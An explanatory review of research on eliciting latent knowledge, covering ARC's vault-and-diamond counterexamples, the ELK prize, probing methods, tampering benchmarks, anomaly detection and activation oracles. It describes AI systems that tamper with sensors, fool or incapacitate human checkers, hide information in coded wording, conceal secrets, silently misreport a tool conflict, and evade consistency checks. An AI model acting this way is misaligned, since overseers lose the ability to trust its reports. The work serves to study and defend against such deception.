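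Another suggestion is to shorten the reporter. It doesn't need to contain a full definition of "diamond" in terms of quarks if it specifies a family of possible definitions and a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly. A search could then find the definition that fits those facts. But "whatever people would take for a diamond" fits them too, so the family would have to exclude it, and nobody knows whether a simple family that does so exists.

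### Checking one answer against another

A human simulator treats each video separately. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but tampering is obvious in one video and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first case looks suspicious, even if each answer is convincing on its own.

A subtler check uses probabilities. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened, so the diamond will look safe about 2% of the time.

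Some plans repeatedly access a particular location in the computer's memory. The predictor has inferred that this can corrupt the camera, so for these plans it predicts a 49% chance of tampering and about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe. A person can notice that a plan accesses this location but doesn't know that the access matters, so their estimates stay at 1% and 2%.

Half of the forecast videos for these plans show a safe diamond. For each of those, the human simulator infers that the vault either stopped the robber or tampered with the sensors. A person would find these equally likely, and either one is enough to explain the video. Across all the plans, the human simulator therefore gives each event a probability of about 25% but gives well under 1% to both happening together, whereas independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct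 translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber, and in its answers the two events coincide about as often as independent events would.

Developers could penalise this strong negative correlation. The vault may only have the resources to do one or the other, and honest answers would then also be negatively correlated, but less strongly than the human simulator's. When people expect the diamond to look safe more often than the predictor does, the correlation that reveals the human simulator is positive instead.

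If developers randomly choose which answers to compare, a bad reporter has to keep its answers consistent across a vast number of possible comparisons. Answering honestly could then be the easiest way to stay consistent.

A sufficiently sophisticated reporter could still pass. It would start with the human simulator's answers, work out which correlations would look suspicious, and change some answers to push those correlations the other way. It could end up looking more consistent than the direct translator. It would need to find where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the compute-heavy predictor many times. But a model of intermediate size might reveal the same mistakes. Christiano and colleagues imagine an intermediate model twice the size of the human model, with a predictor a trillion times the human model's size. The bad reporter could run the intermediate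 model many times and still use less compute than direct translation.

The researchers call this argument very far from watertight. They were most excited about a related idea, examining *why* a reporter is consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers might meet this expectation because the predictor has a neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them. A human simulator's answers meet it largely because the simulator searches for stories that people would find consistent. Training might favour reporters that are consistent for the first kind of reason, but the researchers had neither a precise definition of a reason nor a settled way to use one.

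### Requiring the translation to survive imagined changes

In June 2021, Christiano considered a condition on the translation itself. It involves changes that people can describe in ordinary language, such as "turn the camera slightly to the left". For a change t, let f′(t, s′) be the AI's state after the change and f(t, s) the human state after it. The condition is:

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

In other words, changing the situation and then translating it should give the same result as translating it and then making the change.

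For example, suppose a robber has put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, and turning the camera would reveal the screen's edge. If the direct translator translates first, it gets a human state with a screen in front of the camera, and turning the camera in that state reveals the edge. Turning the camera first and then translating gives the same result.

The human simulator gets different results depending on the order of the steps. If it translates first, it gets a real diamond, and turning the camera only shows the diamond from another angle. If it turns the camera first, the video shows the edge of a screen, which a person would recognise as a trick.

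This is difficult because developers have to learn f′ as well as c, and nobody can label what a change does to the AI's state. The easiest f′ to learn may rely on the footage. It would apply the human simulator's map c\* to the AI's state, turn the camera in the resulting human state, and then find an AI state that would produce the new footage. With this f′, the human simulator gives a real diamond seen from another angle in both cases, so it passes the test. Christiano found the approach intuitively appealing but couldn't see how to make it work.

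Even a perfect f′ wouldn't guarantee a useful translation. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* considers a simpler condition in which the only change is the passage of time. If P moves a state forward one step under the human's rules, P′ does the same under the real rules, and C is the translation, then the condition is P(C(s′)) = C(P′(s′)).

Suppose C is the useless map mentioned earlier, which translates every state of the grid into the empty grid, E.

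1. Translate first. C(s′) is E, and an empty grid stays empty under the human's rules, so P(C(s′)) = E.
2. Move forward first. P′(s′) may be full of gliders and soup, but C translates everything into E, so C(P′(s′)) = E.

The two sides are equal for every s′. An honest translation could even do worse, because the human's rules are vague about soup, so its forecasts won't exactly match what happens.

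If C translates every situation into the empty grid, training it on questions would expose the error, because the empty grid implies that there are never any gliders. Imagined changes can also rule out this translation. "Add a glider here" turns the empty grid into a grid with a glider, but C still translates the changed situation into the empty grid.

A less obvious trick is harder to exclude. According to the notes, C might encode the whole world in a computer that runs inside the human's world model. If the human can predict how the computer works, the computer's next state will match the world's next state exactly. This encoding could satisfy the condition while describing a situation completely unlike the real one.

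### Building better sensors

Christiano also considered making the footage harder to imitate. A human simulator has to reproduce everything people observe before it can draw the conclusions they would. If the process of gathering observations were complicated enough, direct translation might become the simpler option. People can't design such a process by themselves, so AI helpers as capable as the system in training would have to invent new sensors and experiments.

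To use these sensors, people would need to know how the readings relate to the world. If a helper built tiny machines to inspect the vault, people would have to ask the helper what the machines' signals meant, so they would again need honest answers about something they didn't understand. Christiano hoped that each generation of helpers might make the next one trustworthy, but he was far from certain.

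Extra capability might also stop being useful at some point. For example, even a very capable helper might only be able to build more and smaller cameras. A human simulator could then assume the best possible set of cameras and predict what people would conclude from it, without modelling how the helper designed each one. Or it could take the roles of the helpers and any adversary, and compute the outcome of their contest.

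He therefore expected better observation to work completely or to give honesty only a modest, constant advantage. It would work completely if no attack could fool the sensors. If some attack could succeed, a human simulator would need only a limited amount of extra machinery to account for the sensors, and a long enough dictionary would outweigh it. He also found it strange to need physical sensors to learn something the model had already inferred.

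A person could visit the vault, but Christiano and colleagues are most worried about an AI that incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that the judges thought the proposal defeated the counterexamples ARC had already published, not that it worked. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had also considered, although several contained ideas that were new to it.

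One group of proposals rewarded reporters for giving varied answers. If one plan keeps the diamond safe and another steals it but shows the camera a fake image, so that the two videos are identical, only the direct translator's answer changes. Rewarding answers that are hard to predict from the footage, or that change with the predictor's state, should therefore favour the direct translator.

The counterexample is a reporter that works out which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and how likely each is, then picks one using the predictor's state as a random seed. If a diamond is in one of two closed boxes, the reporter might answer "A" when some irrelevant number inside the predictor is even and "B" when it is odd. Its answers vary just as much as honest ones but have nothing to do with where the diamond is. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the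 best proposals of this kind received honourable mentions.

Other entrants tried to reward variation only when it was useful. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter would score well if its answers helped. Random choices seem much less useful than accurate descriptions. But the reporter can hide a code in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. The Alignment Research Center thinks such simple codes are almost always available.

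Entrants responded by restricting the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. A reporter could still encode information in details that the evidence leaves open. Details about the far side of the Moon are an extreme example, and developers could avoid asking about them. But if the footage fits both possibilities, the evidence also leaves open whether someone tampered with the camera, which the owners need to know. The Alignment Research Center accepted that efficient codes of this kind require a further pessimistic assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

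Another prize-winning entry would penalise abrupt changes in the answers. Suppose a robber keeps raising a screen in front of the camera, twice as fast each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then says that the diamond is safe. But a small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stored its conclusions as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" could reverse a conclusion, and honest answers would then change abruptly too.

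Several other approaches tried to exploit the predictor's structure:

| Proposal | Why it should favour direct translation | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Let the reporter read only a small, fixed part of the predictor | That part may contain the answer but not the full video | The predictor may store the same kind of fact in different places each time |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression may remove what the reporter needs to predict human beliefs | The best compression may simulate a person and keep only their conclusions |
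| Use the reporter to edit one fact in the predictor, then check the other answers | A false translation should edit the wrong thing and produce implausible results | The reporter can treat the edit as a coded instruction and invent plausible answers |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A small update should keep an honest reporter honest | A new way of predicting may appear suddenly and need its own dictionary |

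Some entrants proposed making honesty useful to the predictor by handing part of its work to an AI that reasons with the human world model. The predictor would then have to describe the situation in human terms to get any help. The Alignment Research Center replies that the predictor could invent a different situation, such as a room with a computer whose output matters greatly. The helper AI would then work out what the computer does, and so do a calculation the predictor needed for something else.

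Hubinger described a more natural failure of the same idea. The predictor could send footage from imaginary cameras throughout the vault to the helper. The footage would be accurate and useful in ordinary cases, but a good enough trick could fool the imaginary cameras too.

Developers could also look directly for signs that a reporter contains a model of human reasoning, for example by testing how easily they could adapt it to predict other human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a human simulator scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could reuse any part of it. If human simulation is much simpler than direct translation, it may remain simpler even when scrambled.

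### Modelling what people say and what is true

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues start from the distinction between claims and facts. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Both parts are supposed to track uncertainty, so that the system doesn't commit to one theory when several fit.

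In the vault example, the system would treat a labeller's "yes" as an event to explain. The diamond's presence could cause that answer, and so could a convincing fake. The system could therefore give a 99% probability to "the labeller will say that the diamond is there" and a 1% probability to "the diamond is there". An ordinary reporter has to match the labeller's answer, but this system can predict the answer and still treat it as mistaken.

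The separation helps most when labels are wrong. If a fake fools a labeller, her label no longer pulls the system's answers towards the same mistake, as long as the system's theories include a good explanation of how the fake worked.

But the system could still end up simulating a human because of how it interprets words. It learns what "the diamond is there" means at least partly from how people use the phrase, and the reading "a careful viewer would conclude that the diamond is there" fits their ordinary statements as well as the literal one. If the system adopted that reading, it would give separate probabilities to what a particular labeller says and what a careful viewer would conclude, and the owners couldn't learn from either where the diamond was.

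Human language contains some evidence against reading "the diamond is there" as "the diamond appears to be there". People say things like "it looked as if the diamond was there, but it was a fake", which makes little sense on that reading. But the system could instead take the phrase to mean that people would conclude, after a thorough investigation, that the diamond was there. It would then be wrong only about tricks that no investigation would uncover, which are the ones the owners can't check.

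A neural network also has to approximate the ideal probabilities, and developers can't directly check its approximation for facts that nobody can observe. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it provides no experimental evidence about how a finished system would answer when the footage was fake.

### Worst-case constructions and likely failures

The reporters in these counterexamples only have to be possible, because Christiano and colleagues want methods that work even in the worst case. They worry that a method that works on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. Counterexamples on paper also let them consider many methods in the time it would take to build and test one.

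Some of these counterexamples seem quite likely to arise in practice. Training cases that people understand will often need only easy inferences, which makes a penalty on time less effective. Smoothness is a poor guide to honesty because small changes can have large consequences in ordinary physics. For example, a slight difference in a ball's momentum can decide whether it hits something. Hidden codes in wording could also arise without unusual assumptions about the world.

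The reporter that memorises its predictor is more contrived, because it needs a predictor that is simple to describe but hard to translate, and large neural networks are not simple to describe. Christiano and colleagues see significant promise in this penalty when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they think is typically the case. The possibility of a thoroughly scrambled human simulator doesn't show that training would find one. The robber who steals only if undetected is an intermediate case. His exact plan is unusual, but a time penalty would generally encourage shortcuts, some of which might depend on what people will believe.

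Many machine-learning researchers who spoke to Christiano and colleagues were sceptical of theoretical work like this because it lacks good feedback and is only tenuously connected to real risks. Some expected honesty to generalise naturally, and others thought weaker systems could help solve the problem before it became serious. Christiano and colleagues share some of the concerns about theory, but they argue that their counterexamples are concrete enough to provide feedback and that a list of possible failures would help experimenters know what to look for.

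One reader of their report thought the method of argument might prove too much. If the human simulator is simpler and faster, any remedy must push training towards something that takes more compute, and developers who skip the remedy will have an advantage. The reply was that the reporter should account for only a small part of the total compute. If training it takes 10% as much compute as training the predictor, doubling that raises the figure to only 20%. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts could be a much greater disadvantage, because it might make the predictions worse.

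Burns and colleagues didn't test the penalties described here, but their experiments on weak supervisors offer some indirect evidence. Their reward for confidence shows that changing the training objective can help a great deal when copying the supervisor takes some effort, but do little when copying is trivial.

Christiano and colleagues would combine the methods if they had to protect a real system at short notice. They would train many reporters with different penalties, data and labellers, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter detected tampering. Reporters that have learned to simulate people should all miss a good fake, so even one honest reporter could be enough to reveal it. This would stop working if training rewarded some reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing.

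Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. He and his colleagues thought the combined methods could plausibly work in practice when the main difficulty was translating unfamiliar concepts. They were much more pessimistic about very large predictors that learn or plan internally. Such a predictor might train a smaller model while it runs, and that inner model could infer things that the reporter never learned to translate.

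## Reading a model's knowledge from its internal state

Researchers can look inside the predictor for whatever represents the fact they care about, instead of training a reporter to answer honestly. If they found the part of its state that tracks the diamond, they could read that part and ignore the system's answers.

The usual tool is a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

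p = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for the text x, θ is the list of the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b but does not change the model. Geometrically, θ defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far each text's activations lie along it.

A probe trained on human labels takes the predictor's internal state and returns an answer, so it is a reporter. Even if the labels are correct, the probe may learn any of several directions, equally "the diamond is there", "a viewer would think the diamond is there", or "the model is about to say the diamond is there".

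A linear probe restricts what a bad reporter can do. It only takes a weighted sum of the predictor's activations, so it can't work out what a person would conclude from the footage, and it can copy that conclusion only if the predictor already represents it. The same restriction can also stop a probe from reporting the truth, because a predictor whose concepts don't map neatly onto ours may have no single direction for "diamond". Linear probes therefore suit models whose concepts are already close to ours.

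### Contrast-consistent search

One way to avoid copying the labellers is to use no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed finding the truth by its logic, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻).
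2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
3. Train a linear probe to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions.
4. Answer each question with the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

The two losses are:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

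confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Suppose the probe gives "Cats are mammals: yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Cats are mammals: no" a probability of 0.2. These should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.01. The confidence loss is 0.2², or 0.04. A probe that always returned 0.5 would have a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25.

Neither loss determines which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the known answers and kept the more accurate one, though they also described a way to choose without those answers.

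They tested the method on ten datasets covering subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. Its average accuracy over five models was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on that model was 82.1% without the misleading questions and 83.8% with them.

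This was early evidence that a model's activations can contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. But the test involved no unfamiliar concepts. People had already labelled every answer, and the misleading questions only made the model less likely to give the right one.

### Consistent probes that track something else

A viewer's opinions can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the two losses don't favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could return 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ if a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one is always 0, so both losses are zero. A set of 1,000 questions has 2^1,000 possible patterns of yes-or-no answers, and any of them can give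 zero loss in the same way.

The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that the probe could be linear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

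In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of each review. Her opinions were random, and the probes learned to predict them instead of the reviews' sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general outlook but not her opinion of any particular text. The task was to classify texts by topic. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, and on texts about companies, almost half of them learned her opinion.

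Alice has the same role as a labeller in the vault example. A probe that follows her opinion when it conflicts with the facts is a human simulator, even though nobody trained it on her answers. But the researchers designed the prompts to make her opinion prominent, and in a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only after several emphatic repetitions. The results show that the method can pick up a person's opinion, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

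Consistency may also matter less than the method's name suggests. Farquhar and colleagues cite a finding that taking the direction in which the paired activations differ most works 97% to 98% as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this approach assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. In the vault example, that feature could instead be what the viewer believes.

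### Quirky models

To test whether probes follow a model's knowledge or its output, researchers need models whose output reliably differs from their knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of twelve datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob".

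Bob's label errors are systematic, meaning they follow rules. He accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he says yes if it lies east of Greenwich. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he checks only whether the second contains words like "not" and "never".

The main test combined two difficulties. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice's prompts, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. A probe trained to follow Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The share of this gap that each method recovered was:

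| How the probe finds its direction | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on paired "true" and "false" versions | 75% |
| Difference between average true and false activations, paired versions | 72% |
| The same difference, single prompts | 69% |
| Logistic regression, single prompts | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis, single prompts | 60% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 54% |
| Direction of greatest variation between paired versions | 54% |

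The best probe scored 0.79. When questions weren't restricted by difficulty, so only the name changed, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. Fine-tuning had barely affected the models' knowledge. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap.

Probes worked best on middle layers. Early layers contained little useful information, and probes on late layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers chose the earliest layer whose score above chance, on the type of question used for training, was at least 95% of the best layer's. For example, if chance was 0.50 and the best layer scored 0.90, they would take the first layer to reach 0.88. This rule requires no labels from Bob's prompts, so a developer could use it without knowing when the model was wrong.

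The last two methods in the table need no labels, so in principle they can also learn from hard questions and from Bob's prompts, but the shares recovered fell to 15% and 36% when the researchers gave them all the data. When these methods worked at all, they had the advantage of rarely following the model's output.

These results are encouraging, but the probes were trained with correct labels on some questions that Bob's rules get wrong, so a probe that detected what Bob would say would have failed in training. The training data could not distinguish a probe that detected the truth from one that detected whatever the model was about to output. In the vault, the owners have no correct labels for cases that fool the labeller, so they cannot rule out a probe that detects what the labeller would say in this way.

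Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't run the test on questions human experts can't answer, because they would have had no correct answers to score it with. The models' answers therefore hid only facts that people already knew and could put into words, such as a sum or a city's location.

### Measurement tampering

A closer copy of the vault needs training cases where the sensors are always right and test cases where they may be wrong. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets with this structure. Each has a trusted set, where all measurements match the truth, and a larger untrusted set, where some don't. When all the measurements look good, the example is a "real positive" if that is because the outcome is good, and a "fake positive" if it is because something altered the measurements. A detector has to rank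 real positives above fake ones without being told the true outcome of any untrusted example.

The simplest dataset consists of short Python programs. A vault is a list that starts with a diamond object in it, and a robber and a protector then run code that may change it. Three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and description. Each training set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 2,000 are fake positives.

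The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, which made it the equivalent of the vault's predictor. They compared two baselines that only fine-tuned the model, one on trusted examples and one on everything, with five other methods:

- A plain probe learns from the trusted examples which cases are good.
- A tampering probe learns to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, which may be the result of failed tampering.
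- A "dirtiness" probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes will look even stranger than unfamiliar real cases.
- Concept erasure removes the direction that predicts "all measurements are good", then trains a probe on the trusted examples using what remains.
- Exclusion fine-tuning stops training the overall prediction on untrusted cases where every measurement looks good, so that the model doesn't learn to count successful tampering as a good outcome.

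| Dataset | What the detector has to find out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Whether the diamond is still in the list | Four methods clearly beat the baselines |
| Stories | Whether an AI really earned its target profit or fooled an auditor | The tampering probe did best, followed by the dirtiness probe and concept erasure |
| Text properties | Whether a text met a condition or only looks as if it did | The tampering probe did best |
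| Programs | Whether a program is correct or only passes its tests | No method beat the baselines |

To set a ceiling for comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained probes on the true answers. No other method came near it on the last three datasets. They describe the diamond results inconsistently, reporting in one passage that four methods came close to the ceiling and in another that none did.

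On the stories, probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they usually ranked fake successes above real ones, even though all their training labels were correct. Christiano and colleagues feared that a careful training set could still lead to this failure. Here, though, the cause was some feature of the stories that happened to point to the wrong answer, and nobody showed that the probes had learned the auditor's view.

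The tampering probe depends on tampering that sometimes fails. In the diamond dataset, 3,000 of the untrusted programs left some measurements good and others bad, which gave the probe many examples to learn from. The last two datasets had no cases where a failed attempt left strong evidence, and the researchers don't know whether this explains the poorer results. A vault AI that tampered only when it was sure to succeed would leave little evidence of this kind. The datasets were also fixed, so no system was trying to evade the detectors.

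These benchmarks include corrupted observations, but the correct answer is always an ordinary fact in human terms. In the stories, it is GPT-4's answer to whether the money was really in the bank.

### Predictions made for unusual reasons

In November 2022, Christiano suggested mechanistic anomaly detection, a way to protect the vault that might not require translating the predictor's concepts. Developers would collect cases they trust, find out why the predictor forecasts that the sensors will agree in those cases, and check whether the same reason explains its forecast for a new plan. Normally the camera and the scales agree because a diamond affects both. If a new plan makes them agree by setting each reading separately, the forecast has a different cause, and the owners can reject the plan.

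To do this, the owners only need to notice that something other than the usual cause is producing the forecast. They don't need to know which part of the predictor represents the diamond, which could be a great advantage if the predictor's concepts were unlike ours. The drawback is that they might also reject a plan that protects the diamond in an entirely new way, which would make the system less useful.

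Mallen and colleagues tested a simple version on their quirky models. They ran a probe on every layer, recorded the outputs for Alice's easy questions and measured how far the outputs for each new case were from that pattern. The best detectors, which were given no examples of Bob's prompts, distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an average score of 0.95.

The detectors might have recognized Bob's questions from the name in the prompt. But they did worst on three datasets where the models hadn't learned to answer very differently for the two characters. This suggests that the detectors were mostly responding to how the model reached its answer, although the test still involved a known name and a known rule.

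The distance between probe outputs is also only a crude measure of whether a model made two predictions for the same reason. Its activations can be similar when the reasons differ, or different when the reason is the same. The ARC researchers want to explain the computation itself, and Roger and colleagues describe their methods as a first experimental attempt to use the structure that ARC's theory suggests. As of 2026, there still appears to be no working tool that fully explains and checks the reasons behind a large network's predictions.

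### Models that answer questions about activations

Researchers have to train a separate probe for each question they want to answer about a model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) instead trains language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers give it a prompt containing placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and add the activations to the placeholder tokens.

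Their main tests use models with secrets. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to give hints about a word without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the model's training data or prompt. On 20 models of this kind, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. When models had to conceal an encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had never been trained on activations from models with secrets.

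These successes depend on what the oracle learned to count as a correct answer. The million or so training examples came from three sources:

| Training task | Examples | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the words before or after the activations | 600,000 | The text itself |
| Answer yes-or-no questions from seven datasets | 336,000 | Existing labels, including which statements are true |
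| Answer questions about the model's instructions | 64,000 | The instructions |

The copying problem appears again here and is clearest in the second row, where correct labels are consistent with both an oracle that reports what is true and one that reports what an informed person would call true.

The other two rows allow a less obvious kind of copying. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. The human simulator works in much the same way, but uses footage instead of text. Such an oracle could answer most of its training questions correctly while ignoring everything else the model had inferred.

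Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning models on the favourite foods, sports and games of 100 invented people, then giving the oracle the activations from a prompt that contained only a name, so the text alone couldn't reveal the answer. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, against about 5% for the same models without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So the oracles read some information that isn't in the text, but not reliably. They also often guess when they should be unsure, because nobody trained them to express doubt.

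*Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends better training conversations, activations from several layers, and text that the examined model wrote. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that needs no labels. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report on it, so that the persona has direct access to the model's state. The persona still has to learn from examples what an honest report is.

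None of the secrets required a new concept. Each was a word, an instruction or a favourite food that people had chosen and hidden, and could check.

### Explanations judged by reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that researchers can train an oracle only where they already know what the activations contain. Their own method doesn't require this knowledge. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer gets more reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original.

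ARC had objected to similar ELK prize entries because a reporter could hide a code in its wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the wording seems to carry little hidden information.

However, training started from human-like answers. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers first taught it to reproduce summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. These summaries describe what a reader would take from the text. Training then rewarded reconstruction of the activations but penalised the verbalizer for changing too much from its starting point. The descriptions went from accounting for 30–40% of the variation in the activations to 60–80%, but they kept the style of the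 summaries.

The descriptions can reveal information the model leaves out of its answers. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. In another test, the model gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions said even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and converted the difference between the original and edited versions into a change in the activations. The model then gave more odd numbers, which is evidence that the descriptions had captured information the model was using.

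But the descriptions also include many false claims about the text, such as quotations that don't appear in it. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Removing a false claim usually harmed the reconstruction less than removing a true one. But removing false claims related to the subject did more harm than removing unrelated ones, so some false claims seem to help the reconstructor.

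Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective allows a description to contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a false account of what the activation does. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "the diamond is safe and the room is quiet" for a faked feed, and "the diamond is safe and the room is bright" for a real one. The reconstructor could tell the two apart perfectly, but the owners would read that the diamond was safe in both cases. Translating the descriptions into French wouldn't expose this code, because it depends on what they claim, not how they are worded.

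There is usually no correct answer to check a description of a model's beliefs against. To test whether the method detects a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the circumstances and checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned evaluation more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. A method can therefore gain some support without labels for each case, but people can easily recognise the thought "this is a test". The vault's owners wouldn't know which circumstances to change or which words to look for to detect the transistor fault.
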